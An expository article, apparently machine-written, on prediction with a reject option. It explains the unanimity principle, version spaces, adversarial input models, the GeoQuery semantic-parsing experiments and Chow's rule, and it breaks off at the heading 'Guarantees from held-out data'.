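# Prediction that must never be wrong when it answers: guarantees against worst-case inputs and against typical ones

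## Predictors that may refuse, and who chooses their inputs

A predictor with a reject option is a program that returns, for each input, either an output or the message "don't know". The research goes back to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957, and it has gone under several names since, among them selective classification and classification with abstention. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, put the practical question with an example. Somebody asks a system how many painkillers to take. Should the system guess, or reply "don't know"? They prefer "don't know" to a costly mistake, and they go on to ask for something much stronger than caution: a system that learns from data and whose every answer, on any input at all, is guaranteed to be correct. (The system they built handled questions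 about US geography, not medicine.)

Refusing to predict helps only if there is a sensible fallback. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, mention a conservative default rule for content moderation and human review for medical diagnosis or autonomous driving.

The strength of a guarantee depends heavily on where the inputs come from. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways new inputs can differ from the training data. The difference can be unintentional. For example, a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 may miss the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes, since no training scan showed them. The difference can also be deliberate, as when spammers keep producing new variants of explicit images to get past detectors.

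### The dose example

Suppose a drug is harmless below some unknown dose θ and harmful at θ or above. This rule is the function to be learned. In two tests, a dose of 40 was harmless and a dose of 60 was harmful.

The model class is the set of functions that the designer admits as possible truths, here one function for each value of θ. The result at 40 rules out every threshold of 40 or less, and the result at 60 rules out every threshold above 60. Every threshold above 40 and up to 60 remains possible. These remaining functions form the candidate set, which the literature calls the version space. In symbols, with F for the model class and (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the training examples,

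C = { f in F : f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i }.

Every candidate gives "harmless" for a new dose of 30 and "harmful" for a dose of 75. The candidates disagree about a dose of 50, because a threshold of 45 makes it harmful, a threshold of 55 makes it harmless, and the data fit both thresholds equally well. The safe set is the set of inputs on which all candidates give the same output, which here means the doses up to 40 and the doses from 60 upward. The doses strictly between 40 and 60 make up the disagreement region.

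Khani and colleagues' unanimity principle is to answer on the safe set and refuse everywhere else. As long as the true function is one of the candidates, any output on which they all agree is correct. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) had already studied this rule for problems with two possible labels in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. An ordinary learner picks one threshold that fits, say 50, and answers every question. If the true threshold is 42, that learner wrongly labels a dose of 45 harmless.

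A refusing predictor's precision is the share of its answers that are correct, and its coverage is the share of inputs it answers. When every answer is correct, coverage equals recall, the term Khani and colleagues use. If requests are spread evenly over doses from 0 to 100, a predictor using the unanimity principle answers 80% of them. If all requests fall between 45 and 55, it answers none. The choice of requests therefore affects coverage but not the correctness of any answer given.

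Papers count errors differently. El-Yaniv and Wiener define risk as the average loss on the *answered* inputs, which for right-or-wrong labels is one minus precision. Goldwasser and colleagues divide by *all* inputs. If a predictor gets 100 requests, answers 10 and is wrong once, its error rate is 10% by the first definition and 1% by the second. A predictor can lower the second rate just by refusing more, so that rate means little unless the refusal rate is reported with it.

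All of this depends on realizability, the assumption that the true function belongs to the model class. Khani and colleagues call a model well-specified when this holds. In the dose example, it means that if one dose is harmful, every larger dose is too. An antibiotic may violate this assumption if leaving an infection untreated counts as harm, because a dose of 5 is then harmful for being too small. Every candidate would still label that dose harmless, so they would all agree on the wrong answer.

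### Inputs drawn at random

Most of learning theory assumes that inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which the learner need not know. For example, an urn might hold tickets with a dose written on each. Someone repeatedly draws a ticket, notes the dose and puts the ticket back, which produces the inputs for both the training examples and the later requests. Below, ordinary inputs are those drawn independently from the fixed distribution, and injected inputs are those an adversary places among them.

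Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984, is the standard guarantee for this setting. The designer chooses a tolerated error rate ε and a tolerated chance of failure δ. For any distribution, a PAC learner given enough training examples must have probability at least 1 − δ of finding a function whose error rate on new draws is at most ε. "Probably" refers to δ, because the training draws may be unrepresentative, and "approximately" refers to ε.

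The learner may pick any dose threshold that fits n random examples. Its mistakes all lie between its own threshold and the true one. On each side of the true threshold, the doses closest to it form a stretch with probability ε. If at least one training dose falls in each stretch, the learner's threshold cannot lie beyond those doses, so its error rate is at most ε. All n draws miss a given stretch with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the chance of an error rate above ε is at most 2(1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and a failure chance of 5%, 368 random doses are enough.

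Richer model classes need more examples, and the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) measures how rich a class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can label a single dose either way, but no threshold makes the lower of two doses harmful and the higher one harmless. A class of windows, in which doses are harmful between a lower and an upper limit, has VC dimension 2 because it can label two doses in all four ways but cannot label three increasing doses harmful, harmless, harmful. Yu and Blanchard build on the classical result that, when inputs are independent draws, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

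Thresholds are among the easiest classes to learn from random draws, but a predictor that must answer every time can't limit its errors on them when an adversary chooses the inputs. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) uses thresholds as its example. Suppose the possible thresholds are those above 40 and up to 60, and the adversary begins with a dose of 50. If the predictor answers "harmful", the adversary declares the dose harmless, which leaves the thresholds above 50 and up to 60. If the predictor answers "harmless", the adversary declares it harmful, which leaves those above 40 and up to 50. The adversary then picks a dose in the middle of the remaining range and repeats the process. Each round produces an error and still leaves a range of thresholds that fit all the labels so far, so the errors continue for as many rounds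 as the adversary likes. If the predictor does not randomize, the adversary can work out a suitable threshold in advance and label every dose truthfully. The Littlestone dimension governs the number of errors in this game, and it is infinite for thresholds.

### What an adversary can do

The word "adversary" often means quite different things in papers that promise safety against one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) separates an attacker's knowledge from the attacker's capabilities, such as querying the model or controlling the training data, the source code or the model's parameters. No guarantee about a learned function can hold if an attacker can rewrite the program, so the theory of refusal leaves aside control over the source code and parameters and considers five other powers.

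| Power | In the dose example | Nearest term in NIST's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which correctly labelled training examples the learner gets | The adversary withholds every test result between 10 and 90 | Training data control with a label limit ("clean-label") |
| Choosing test inputs | The adversary asks only about doses between 40 and 60 | Testing data control |
| Seeing the trained model | The adversary knows that the model uses a threshold of 50 | White-box knowledge |
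| Adapting to earlier answers | The adversary picks the next dose after the answer on 50 | Query access |
| Altering training labels | The adversary records 60 as harmless | Training data control without a label limit |

The match with the official terms is loose in places. NIST describes testing data control as adding perturbations to test samples, but Goldwasser and colleagues allow any test input. This is reasonable because the spammers in their example evade detectors with crude changes, such as placing a large coloured rectangle over the picture.

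An adversary who chooses training examples but leaves the labels true can only make the candidate set larger. For example, if 10 and 90 are the only results, a predictor using the unanimity principle refuses to answer for anything between them and is still right on the rest.

An adversary gains most from seeing the trained model when the predictor makes occasional errors. Goldwasser and colleagues consider an adversary who knows the training data, the true function, the learning algorithm and the trained classifier before picking the test inputs. This adversary needs to find only one error, because they can send the same input repeatedly. If a threshold predictor is wrong on 1% of ordinary doses, someone who finds one of those doses can make it wrong on every request they send. To counter this, Goldwasser and colleagues let the learner see the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before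 it decides which to refuse.

When inputs arrive one at a time and the learner keeps learning, it matters whether the adversary can adapt. Yu and Blanchard call an adversary *oblivious* if it decides in advance when to inject inputs and which ones to inject. An *adaptive* adversary may base each decision on all of the learner's earlier outputs and on the ordinary inputs so far. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) requires even an adaptive adversary to decide whether to inject before it sees the ordinary input that would otherwise have come in that round. Goel and colleagues point out that an injected input is a test input when it arrives and a training example afterwards, so the learner faces both types of attack at once. The learner receives the true label after every round under full feedback,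 but only after rounds in which it gave an answer under censored feedback.

Four of the five powers leave every label true, so under realizability the true function always stays in the candidate set. Altering even one label can remove it. Suppose the true threshold is 55 and the adversary records a dose of 60 as harmless. The remaining candidates all have thresholds above 60, so they wrongly agree that a dose of 58 is harmless.

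When the number of alterations has a known limit, Khani and colleagues repair the method by keeping every function that disagrees with the training data no more often than the limit allows. This can make the predictor refuse more inputs. With the two results at 40 and 60 and one possible alteration, every threshold disagrees with at most one label, so the predictor has to refuse all doses. If we add a harmless result at 30 and a harmful one at 70, only the thresholds above 30 and up to 70 remain, and the predictor can answer for doses outside that range.

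### Three demands

The unanimity principle requires *no error on any answered input*. This is a worst-case guarantee because it holds for every input, whoever chose it. El-Yaniv and Wiener use "perfect learning" for a closely related requirement, zero risk with certainty rather than with the high probability that PAC learning requires. They assume that the training examples are drawn independently, an assumption Khani and colleagues do not need. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) uses the older name "reliable learning" for the version in which an adversary picks a sequence of inputs and the learner must limit its refusals while making no mistakes. A predictor that refuses every input satisfies the requirement, so any useful result must also provide some coverage.

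A typical-case guarantee instead bounds the error rate over inputs drawn from a fixed distribution. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's illustration, the designer specifies an error of, say, 2%, and the learner should, with high probability, produce a predictor that stays within that limit and has the largest possible coverage. PAC learning is the special case without refusals. Because the guarantee concerns an average, it gives no assurance about any particular dose someone asks about.

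The remaining demand is *few errors against an adversary, with refusals counted only on ordinary inputs*. In the version of Goldwasser and colleagues, training inputs come from a distribution P and test inputs from an arbitrary distribution Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the refusal rate on P and the error rate on Q must add up to at most ε. Goel and colleagues moved the idea to a stream of T inputs, in which an adversary may inject as many as it likes. The learner's performance then consists of two counts:

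- errors: the number of rounds, ordinary or injected, in which the learner gives a wrong answer;
- charged refusals: the number of ordinary rounds in which it refuses.

The learner is never told which rounds were ordinary. Refusals on injected inputs must not count against it, or the requirement would be impossible to meet for many classes. An adversary could fill the stream with doses from whatever range is still in doubt, and each time the learner would have to either risk a wrong guess or add to its count of refusals.

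Whether it is reasonable to leave refusals unpenalized depends on the use. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a processor that guesses which branch a program will take and starts work on it early. A wrong guess wastes computation, whoever supplied the program. If the processor waits instead, it misses a speed-up on ordinary work, but on an attacker's input it does no worse than a processor that never guesses.

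## The case for being right on every answered input

A low average error gives little protection against anything that searches for the errors. Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2017), in *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, consider a model that errs on 1% of instances and warn that "agents maximize, adversaries minimize". An adversary who finds one dose the model gets wrong can keep asking about it. An agent can do similar damage without meaning to. If a program compares thousands of doses and picks the one with the highest predicted benefit, it tends to land on the model's mistakes, because predictions are high where the model overestimates the drug as well as where the drug works well.

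If the true function is in the model class, a predictor that follows the unanimity principle is never wrong when it answers, and no rule with the same guarantee can answer more often. Both results have short proofs. The main technical contribution of Khani and colleagues is a way to check that every candidate agrees using only two of them, even when there are infinitely many.

### Why a unanimous answer is correct

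Let f* be the true function, C the candidate set, and x any input in the safe set. By realizability, f* belongs to the model class. The training outputs came from f*, so f* fits all of them and therefore belongs to C. All functions in C, including f*, give the same output on x, so that output is f*(x).

No step of this proof depends on a distribution, so the conclusion is the same whether x was drawn at random or chosen by someone who spent a year studying the predictor. The proof also doesn't depend on the number of training examples or how they were chosen. A single example is enough for the guarantee, although the predictor will then refuse almost everything. El-Yaniv and Wiener consider only two labels, but the same reasoning covers any type of output, including numbers, sentences and database queries.

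Agreement implies correctness only because f* is among the candidates. Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, applies the same rule to the final stage of image classifiers. Its guarantee is only that all final stages consistent with the labelled images and the stated constraints agree on a new image. Showing that they are also right requires further conditions.

The learner doesn't have to know C exactly. Any set that contains C also contains f*, so if every function in that set agrees on x, the answer is still correct. Adding functions can create disagreements but can't remove them, so a learner that works with too large a set may refuse more often but stays just as precise. Khani and colleagues use this twice to reduce the computation the rule needs.

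### Why no rule with this guarantee can answer more

For any input x outside the safe set, at least two candidates disagree. If a rule answers y anyway, at least one candidate g gives a different output. Since g fits every training example, the data doesn't rule it out as the truth. If g is the truth, y is wrong, and the rule would still output y because its training data would be exactly the same.

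So any rule that answers outside the safe set is wrong for some function the designer considers possible. Khani and colleagues conclude that, given the model class and the training data, the unanimity principle has the best possible recall among rules with 100% precision. This holds for every distribution of inputs, because a rule with 100% precision can answer only on the safe set, and the unanimity principle answers on all of it.

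If inputs are random draws and x has probability zero, a wrong answer on x does not add to the risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener address this in their proof of the same result. They require zero risk with certainty under every distribution, so they only need to construct one under which the bolder rule fails.

In the dose example, 40 was harmless and 60 was harmful. Suppose a rule answers "harmful" for 50. Let the true threshold be 55, so that 50 is harmless, and let 45% of the tickets in the urn be marked 40, 45% marked 60 and 10% marked 50. The first two draws are 40 and then 60 with a probability of about 20%. When that happens, the rule has the same data as before, gives the same answer for 50, and is wrong on one request in ten. The rule therefore does not guarantee zero risk. In the general case of m distinct training inputs, El-Yaniv and Wiener assign probability (1 − ε)/m to each and ε to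 the disputed input.

This is why a demand for zero errors forces the worst-case reading. A designer who believes all inputs are random but insists on never being wrong ends up with the same rule as one who expects an adversary. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) restates El-Yaniv and Wiener's requirement without any distribution, as the condition that for any data sequence, the algorithm never misclassifies a point it chooses to predict.

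El-Yaniv and Wiener's proof depends on the requirement of certainty. With 600 distinct training inputs, the chance that their distribution produces exactly those 600 again is below one in 10²⁵⁰. The proof therefore does not apply to a designer who would accept a failure probability of one in a billion, and such a designer may be able to answer on many more inputs. But if an adversary chooses the input, the probability of drawing x no longer protects the bolder rule, because the adversary will send x if g is the truth.

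### Training data that someone has picked over

An adversary who withholds correctly labelled examples can only enlarge the candidate set, as the case with results at 10 and 90 showed. In general, if one training set contains another, every input that is safe under the smaller set is also safe under the larger one, with the same output.

An adversary who withholds every example can reduce coverage to zero, or to the few inputs on which the whole model class agrees. But no selection of true examples can produce a wrong answer. Ordinary learners lack this protection because they have to fill gaps in the data, and whoever made the gaps can predict how they will be filled. The experiments below include a small example.

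### Questions about geography as equations

Khani and colleagues applied the rule to semantic parsing, the task of translating a question into a query that a database can run. For example, the query for "area of Ohio" is area(OH). They treated a question as a bag of words, which records how often each word occurs and ignores the order, and a query as a bag of predicates, the symbols it is built from.

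In this model class, each word contributes a fixed bag of predicates, possibly empty, regardless of the other words in the question. The output for a question is the sum of its words' contributions. Learning is difficult because a training example shows only the total, not which word contributed which predicate.

Their running example has three training questions:

| Question | area | of | Ohio | cities | in | Iowa | Output |
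|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| area of Iowa | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | area, IA |
| cities in Ohio | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | city, OH |
| cities in Iowa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | city, IA |

The word counts form a matrix S with one row per question and one column per word. The outputs form a matrix T in the same way, with one column per predicate. A mapping is a third matrix M, whose entry in row s and column t is the number of times word s contributes predicate t. Adding up the contributions of the words in a question is then matrix multiplication, and a mapping fits the training data exactly when

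SM = T.

A new question is a row vector x of word counts, and the mapping's output for it is xM.

Exactly four mappings with whole, non-negative entries fit the three examples. The output for "cities in Ohio" contains no IA, so neither "cities" nor "in" can contribute IA, and "Iowa" must contribute it in "cities in Iowa". Similar reasoning shows that "Ohio" contributes OH. The examples don't determine whether "area" or "of" contributes the predicate area, or whether "cities" or "in" contributes city, and these two independent choices give the four mappings.

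All four mappings translate "area of Ohio" as area and OH, although this question is not in the training data. They disagree about "Ohio area", which Khani and colleagues use as an example of a refusal. If a mapping gets the predicate area from the word "of", it translates "Ohio area" as just OH. The learner's only information about English is those three lines, so it has to refuse, even though the refusal looks pedantic to anyone who speaks English.

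### Checking agreement with two integer programs

Far too many mappings fit real data to list them all. One way to check whether they agree on a question is to find the smallest and largest number of times each predicate can appear in the output under any of them. Finding each minimum or maximum means solving an integer linear program, which optimizes a linear quantity over whole numbers subject to linear constraints. The dataset that Khani and colleagues used has 57 predicates, so this would take 114 programs for every question.

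Two programs are enough. Each predicate is given a random number as its weight. If v is the list of weights, the weighted total of a mapping's output is xMv. One program finds the lowest total over all candidate mappings, and the other finds the highest.

If all candidates give the same output, the two scores are equal. If two candidates give different outputs, their scores are equal only when the random numbers satisfy a particular linear equation. Random numbers drawn from a normal distribution satisfy it with probability zero. Equal scores therefore show, with probability 1, that the input is safe.

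Suppose area has a weight of 0.7 and OH has a weight of −1.2. The output for "area of Ohio" has a total weight of −0.5 under all four mappings, so the predictor answers. The output for "Ohio area" has a total weight of −0.5 under two mappings and −1.2 under the other two, so the predictor abstains.

This version keeps the full safe set, but it is slow. The predictor has to solve two integer linear programs for each question, and integer linear programming is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all instances.

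The same approach works with less specific training data. Plain answers are easier to collect than a query for each training question, but they can be ambiguous. Khani and colleagues give the example of "area of Ohio" paired with 44825, which is both Ohio's area in square miles and the zip code of Chatfield, so either query could have produced it. For each training example, they add an unknown that selects one of its possible queries. The predictor then answers only if every consistent combination of a mapping and a set of selections gives the same output, so it can answer without identifying the right query for every example.

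### Replacing all the candidates with two

The first shortcut is to allow fractions, so a word may contribute half a predicate, as long as no contribution is negative. This makes the set of mappings that fit larger, but the set still contains the true mapping, so the answers stay correct.

Allowing words to contribute fractions of a predicate loses some coverage. Suppose a training question contains "the" twice and "capital" once, and its output is a single predicate, capital. If contributions must be whole numbers, "the" can't contribute anything, because its contribution would count twice, so "capital" must supply the predicate. If fractions are allowed, each "the" could contribute half and "capital" nothing. The predictor then can't determine what "capital" contributes, so it doesn't answer the one-word question "capital".

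In return, the candidate set becomes convex, meaning that any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate. In the Ohio example, suppose "area" contributes a share t of the predicate area and "of" contributes the remaining 1 − t, while "cities" contributes a share s of the predicate city and "in" contributes the remaining 1 − s. The candidates then fill a square with t and s between 0 and 1, and the four whole-number mappings are its corners.

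Comparing only two corners of the square can miss a disagreement. If "area" contributes the predicate area at both corners, they agree on "Ohio area" even though the other two corners give a different output. Two points chosen at random inside the square avoid this problem. The output for "Ohio area" contains the predicate area t times, so two points agree on it only if they have the same t. The points with the same t as the first point form a line, and a random second point has probability zero of falling on that line. For "area of Ohio" the count is t + (1 − t) = 1 everywhere in the square, so any two points agree.

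Khani and colleagues prove that this works in any number of dimensions. They fix a mapping M₁ and draw M₂ at random from a ball around it that lies within the candidate set. If the candidates disagree about x, those that agree with M₁ on x form a flat slice with at least one dimension fewer than the whole set. The slice has no volume, so M₂ falls outside it with probability 1. So, with probability 1, M₁ and M₂ agree on x only if all the candidates do.

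Finding the two mappings starts with writing the conditions on M as a list of inequalities. Some of these hold with equality for every candidate. For example, "cities" must contribute exactly zero IA, so the requirement that this entry be at least 0 is always met with equality. A single linear program, which allows fractions and is much easier to solve than its whole-number version, finds a mapping M₁ that satisfies all the other inequalities with room to spare. It also gives a lower bound on that room. The bound is used to compute a radius within which any step from M₁ satisfies every inequality, as long as the step keeps the always-equal conditions equal. M₂ is M₁ plus a random step of that kind.

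All of this happens once, during training. To handle a question, the predictor computes xM₁ and xM₂, returns the result if they are equal, and otherwise refuses to answer. This computation grows only in proportion to the number of words in the question.

### Adding and subtracting training examples

The second shortcut also allows negative contributions, which leaves an ordinary system of linear equations, SM = T. The safe set is then the row space of S, so the predictor can answer x if and only if x is a linear combination of the training inputs.

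One direction has a one-line proof. If x = αᵀS for some list of coefficients α, then every mapping M that fits the data gives xM = αᵀSM = αᵀT, and the right-hand side doesn't depend on M. Several lists of coefficients may produce x, but they all give the same output.

For the other direction, suppose x is not a combination of the rows of S. Then some list of numbers b, one for each word, satisfies Sb = 0 but not xb = 0. Adding b to any column of a candidate mapping changes its output on x but not its outputs on the training data, so at least two candidates disagree about x.

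"Area of Ohio" passes the test:

area of Ohio = cities in Ohio − cities in Iowa + area of Iowa.

Subtracting the words of "cities in Iowa" from those of "cities in Ohio" leaves Ohio minus Iowa. Adding "area of Iowa" cancels Iowa and leaves "area of Ohio". The same operations on the outputs give (city + OH) − (city + IA) + (area + IA) = area + OH. The learner can therefore find the output for "area of Ohio" without determining which word corresponds to which predicate.

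With the second shortcut, the predictor refuses the one-word question "Ohio". When contributions had to be non-negative, "Ohio" had to supply OH. Once negative contributions are allowed, the three training examples also fit a strange mapping in which "Ohio" contributes nothing, "cities" and "area" each contribute an additional OH, and "Iowa" takes one away. This mapping still gives area and OH for "area of Ohio".

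| Version | Contributions allowed | Check on a new question | "area of Ohio" | "Ohio" | "Ohio area" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | Whole numbers from 0 up | Two integer programs | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| Linear program | Any number from 0 up | Compare two mappings | Answers | Answers | Refuses |
| Linear system | Any number, including negative | Row-space test | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |

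The row-space test can also help choose which training questions to label. If a question is a combination of earlier ones, its output follows from theirs, so labelling it adds nothing. Khani and colleagues went through the questions one at a time and requested an output only when the question was not such a combination. They reached the same recall as random selection with half as many labelled examples.

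### An adversary who knows both mappings

The two-mapping check relies on a random draw, which is a concern when an adversary may choose the inputs. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, describe how randomized methods that are reliable on any fixed input can fail when the input depends on the draw.

Their simplest case is a method for estimating the sum of squares of a long list of numbers. It multiplies each number by a random +1 or -1, adds up the results and squares the total. For any list fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average. But someone who knows the random signs can submit them as the list, so that every product is 1. With 1,000 entries, the true sum of squares is then 1,000, but the estimate is 1,000,000. Woodruff and Zhou call an adversary white-box if it sees the internal state and the randomness, and black-box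 if it sees only outputs.

Keeping the draw secret may not help such methods. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that no method that compresses a list by a linear map can keep estimating the list's length correctly when an adversary chooses inputs based on earlier results. *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026) explains that, after enough queries, the outputs may reveal so much of the random draw that the adversary can work out which inputs will break the method.

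Khani and colleagues state their result for a finite set of test inputs fixed before M₂ is drawn, with that draw as the only source of randomness. They don't discuss an adversary who knows both mappings and chooses x after the draw, but their proof can be extended to this case with an additional argument.

For any one unsafe bag of words, the chance of drawing an M₂ that wrongly agrees with M₁ is zero. With a finite vocabulary, the set of possible bags is countable, meaning that they can all be put in a single list, first the bags with one word, then those with two, and so on. If each of countably many events has probability zero, the chance that any of them happens is also zero. So with probability 1, the draw produces a pair of mappings that isn't wrong about any bag, however long, and even an adversary who knows both M₁ and M₂ can't find an input that causes an error.

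Almost every draw here has no bad inputs, whereas with the sum-of-squares method every draw of the signs has some. It also follows that repeated questioning reveals nothing about M₂, since the training data alone determine each answer and refusal.

The argument requires inputs made of whole-number counts. If features could take any real value, an adversary could solve for an input on which M₁ and M₂ agree but other candidates don't. In the linear-system version with 50 features and 20 outputs, such an input exists for almost every draw whenever the training data contain fewer than 30 linearly independent inputs.

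It also needs exact arithmetic. Suppose only one predicate is in doubt, and M₂ gives one word 0.1 more of it than M₁ does and another word 0.2 less. Both mappings give the same output for a question containing the first word twice and the second word once, because the differences cancel. If the differences were random real numbers, the probability that any whole-number word counts could cancel them would be zero. But computers store only fractions, so in this example a cancelling bag always exists, although it may need a huge number of repeated words. Programs also tend to treat very close results as equal, because rounding would otherwise cause needless refusals, and this makes shorter attacks possible.

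Rinard, who co-wrote the unanimity paper, later studied this kind of gap in another setting. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for and found images that a network misclassified even though a verification program had reported that this was impossible. They add that ad hoc patches and parameter tuning don't solve the problem.

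For word bags there is a simple remedy. S and T contain only whole numbers, so a program can do the row-space test in exact fractions, with no random draw. This method gives up the additional coverage that the linear program would have provided.

### Experiments on artificial data

Khani and colleagues first generated data from a mapping they constructed, which guaranteed that the true function was in the model class. The mapping had 50 words (source atoms, in their more general terminology) and 20 predicates (target atoms), and each word contributed zero to two predicates. They made 120 training examples and 50 test examples, each 5 to 10 words long. The words fell into 10 clusters, and all the words in an example came from the same cluster.

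All three versions had 100% precision, but the proof guarantees this, so the result mainly shows that the code worked. Recall is more informative. The linear program and the linear system had lower recall than the integer program when data were scarce, but all three could reach 100% with enough data. The clusters make 100% recall easier to reach. If they were equal in size, each had five words and 12 training examples, which gave more than enough equations to determine every word.

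They then compared the linear-algebra approach with an ordinary learner that uses a single mapping, the one that minimizes squared error on the training data. For each question, the learner computes the counts and rounds each to the nearest whole number. To let it refuse too, they had it answer only if every count, before rounding, was within a set distance of a whole number.

In the three-question example, this learner can go wrong if an adversary removes "cities in Iowa". The two remaining questions share no words, and the standard least-squares solution spreads each output evenly over the three words of its question. "Area", "of" and "Iowa" each contribute a third of area and a third of IA. "Area of Ohio" comes out as two thirds of area, two thirds of IA, one third of city and one third of OH. After rounding, the learner returns the area of Iowa. A threshold below one third would have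 made it refuse, but the designer would have to know that in advance. A learner that follows the unanimity principle refuses the question without any tuning.

Khani and colleagues drew 100 random subsamples of the training data at each of three sizes, 20%, 50% and 70%. At each size, they used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to pick the subsample on which the ordinary learner did worst relative to the unanimous learner, and the one on which the unanimous learner did worst relative to the ordinary learner. The unanimous learner had 100% precision in every case. On some subsamples, the ordinary learner could not reach 100% precision at any threshold.

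The paper describes these inputs as chosen adversarially, but the adversary was weak. It took the worst of only 100 random subsamples, when there are about 10²⁵ ways to choose 24 examples out of 120. This doesn't affect the unanimous predictor's precision, which the proof covers, but it does affect its recall. If the clusters are equal in size, an adversary limited to 24 examples could take them all from two of the ten clusters. The predictor would then have no information about the words in the other eight and would refuse to answer about 80% of a test set spread evenly over the clusters. A random subsample is very unlikely to be so lopsided, so the experiment understates how much a stronger adversary could reduce coverage.

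### Experiments on GeoQuery

The second test used GeoQuery, a standard collection of 880 questions about US geography, such as "what river runs through the most states", each paired with a database query. Khani and colleagues trained on 600 of the questions and tested on the other 280.

Real questions don't fit the bag-of-words model, so the paper adapts it. The model assumes that a word always contributes the same predicates, but "largest" means longest in "largest river" and biggest in "largest city". The paper therefore uses pairs of adjacent words in place of single words. It also replaces place names with their types, merges two predicates into one, and removes every training example that the best-fitting mapping could not reproduce exactly.

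They used the linear-system version throughout, and training took less than 30 seconds. Oddly, it suited the data better than the linear program did. GeoQuery has a predicate that appears in every query unless the question contains a proper noun. A model can express this only if it allows negative contributions, so that a dummy word at the end of every question adds the predicate and a proper noun subtracts it. Allowing negative numbers normally only reduces coverage, but here it also added mappings that the data required.

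The predictor got the predicates right on every question it answered, at every training-set size tested. With the full training set, it answered 70% of the test questions at this level. To turn a bag of predicates into a complete query, the system searched for ways of combining the predicates that had already appeared in the training data, and refused to answer unless there was exactly one. This succeeded for 84% of the answered questions, giving 59% recall on complete queries, again with 100% precision.

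These results are encouraging, but the proof doesn't cover them. Khani and colleagues acknowledge that their modelling assumptions are incorrect for real data. Also, the step that assembles the final query can't choose a correct combination if it never occurred in training. For a question that needs such a combination, the only options left could be wrong ones.

The remaining evidence is statistical and comes from ordinary questions. A recall of 59% is about 165 answers out of 280. If the test questions are independent draws, zero errors in 165 answers is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true error rate of up to about 1.8%. Nobody in this experiment tried to find questions that the predictor would get wrong.

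The best system at the time had 91.1% precision and recall on GeoQuery. On 280 questions, that would be about 255 right and 25 wrong, compared with 165 right, none wrong and 115 refused for Khani and colleagues' system. They caution that the figures are not quite comparable, because the other systems used more hand-designed features and were not designed to guarantee correct answers.

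## The case for bounding the error rate on typical inputs

On GeoQuery, the best competing system gave about 90 more right answers than the unanimous predictor, along with 25 wrong ones. If refusals do no harm, the extra answers outweigh the errors as long as an error does less than 3.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone looking up a river to settle a bet would accept that trade. The unanimity principle rules it out however little harm an error does, whereas a typical-case guarantee lets the designer decide how many errors to accept in exchange for more answers.

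### Chow's rule

Chow's rule gives the best decision when the probability of each possible answer is known. Let an error cost e, a refusal cost r and a right answer nothing. If the most probable answer has probability p, giving it costs (1 − p)e on average, while refusing costs r. The predictor should therefore answer only when

p ≥ 1 − r/e.

If an error is ten times as costly as a refusal, the most probable answer needs a probability of at least 90%.

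In the dose example, suppose the true threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 60. A dose of 45 is then harmless with probability 75%, and a dose of 42 with probability 90%. If an error is ten times as bad as a refusal, Chow's rule answers for doses up to 42 and from 58 upward. If an error is 100 times as bad, the rule refuses everything between 40.2 and 59.8. As this ratio grows without limit, the refused range expands to the whole disagreement region, so in this example the unanimity principle is Chow's rule for someone who considers an error infinitely worse than a refusal.

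A trained model supplies only estimates of these probabilities. A neural network that classifies images typically attaches a number between 0 and 1 to each possible label, and the largest of these serves as its confidence. The model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

Pr(answer is right | confidence = t) = t, for every t.

If a model is right on only 80% of the answers it rates at 95%, Chow's rule will make it answer too often.

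Calibration alone doesn't make refusals useful. A model that is right on 90% of inputs and gives every answer a confidence of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Refusing helps only if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones.

### Selective risk

Selective risk is the error rate on answered inputs alone:

selective risk = Pr(answers and is wrong) / Pr(answers).

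Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if confidence does well at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. With a perfect ranking, a model that is right on 90% of inputs could answer exactly those and refuse the rest.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how far real models fall short of this ideal. They tested on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's internal scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, improved calibration but left the shortfall largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because averaging can change the ranking of inputs.

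### Guarantees from held-out data

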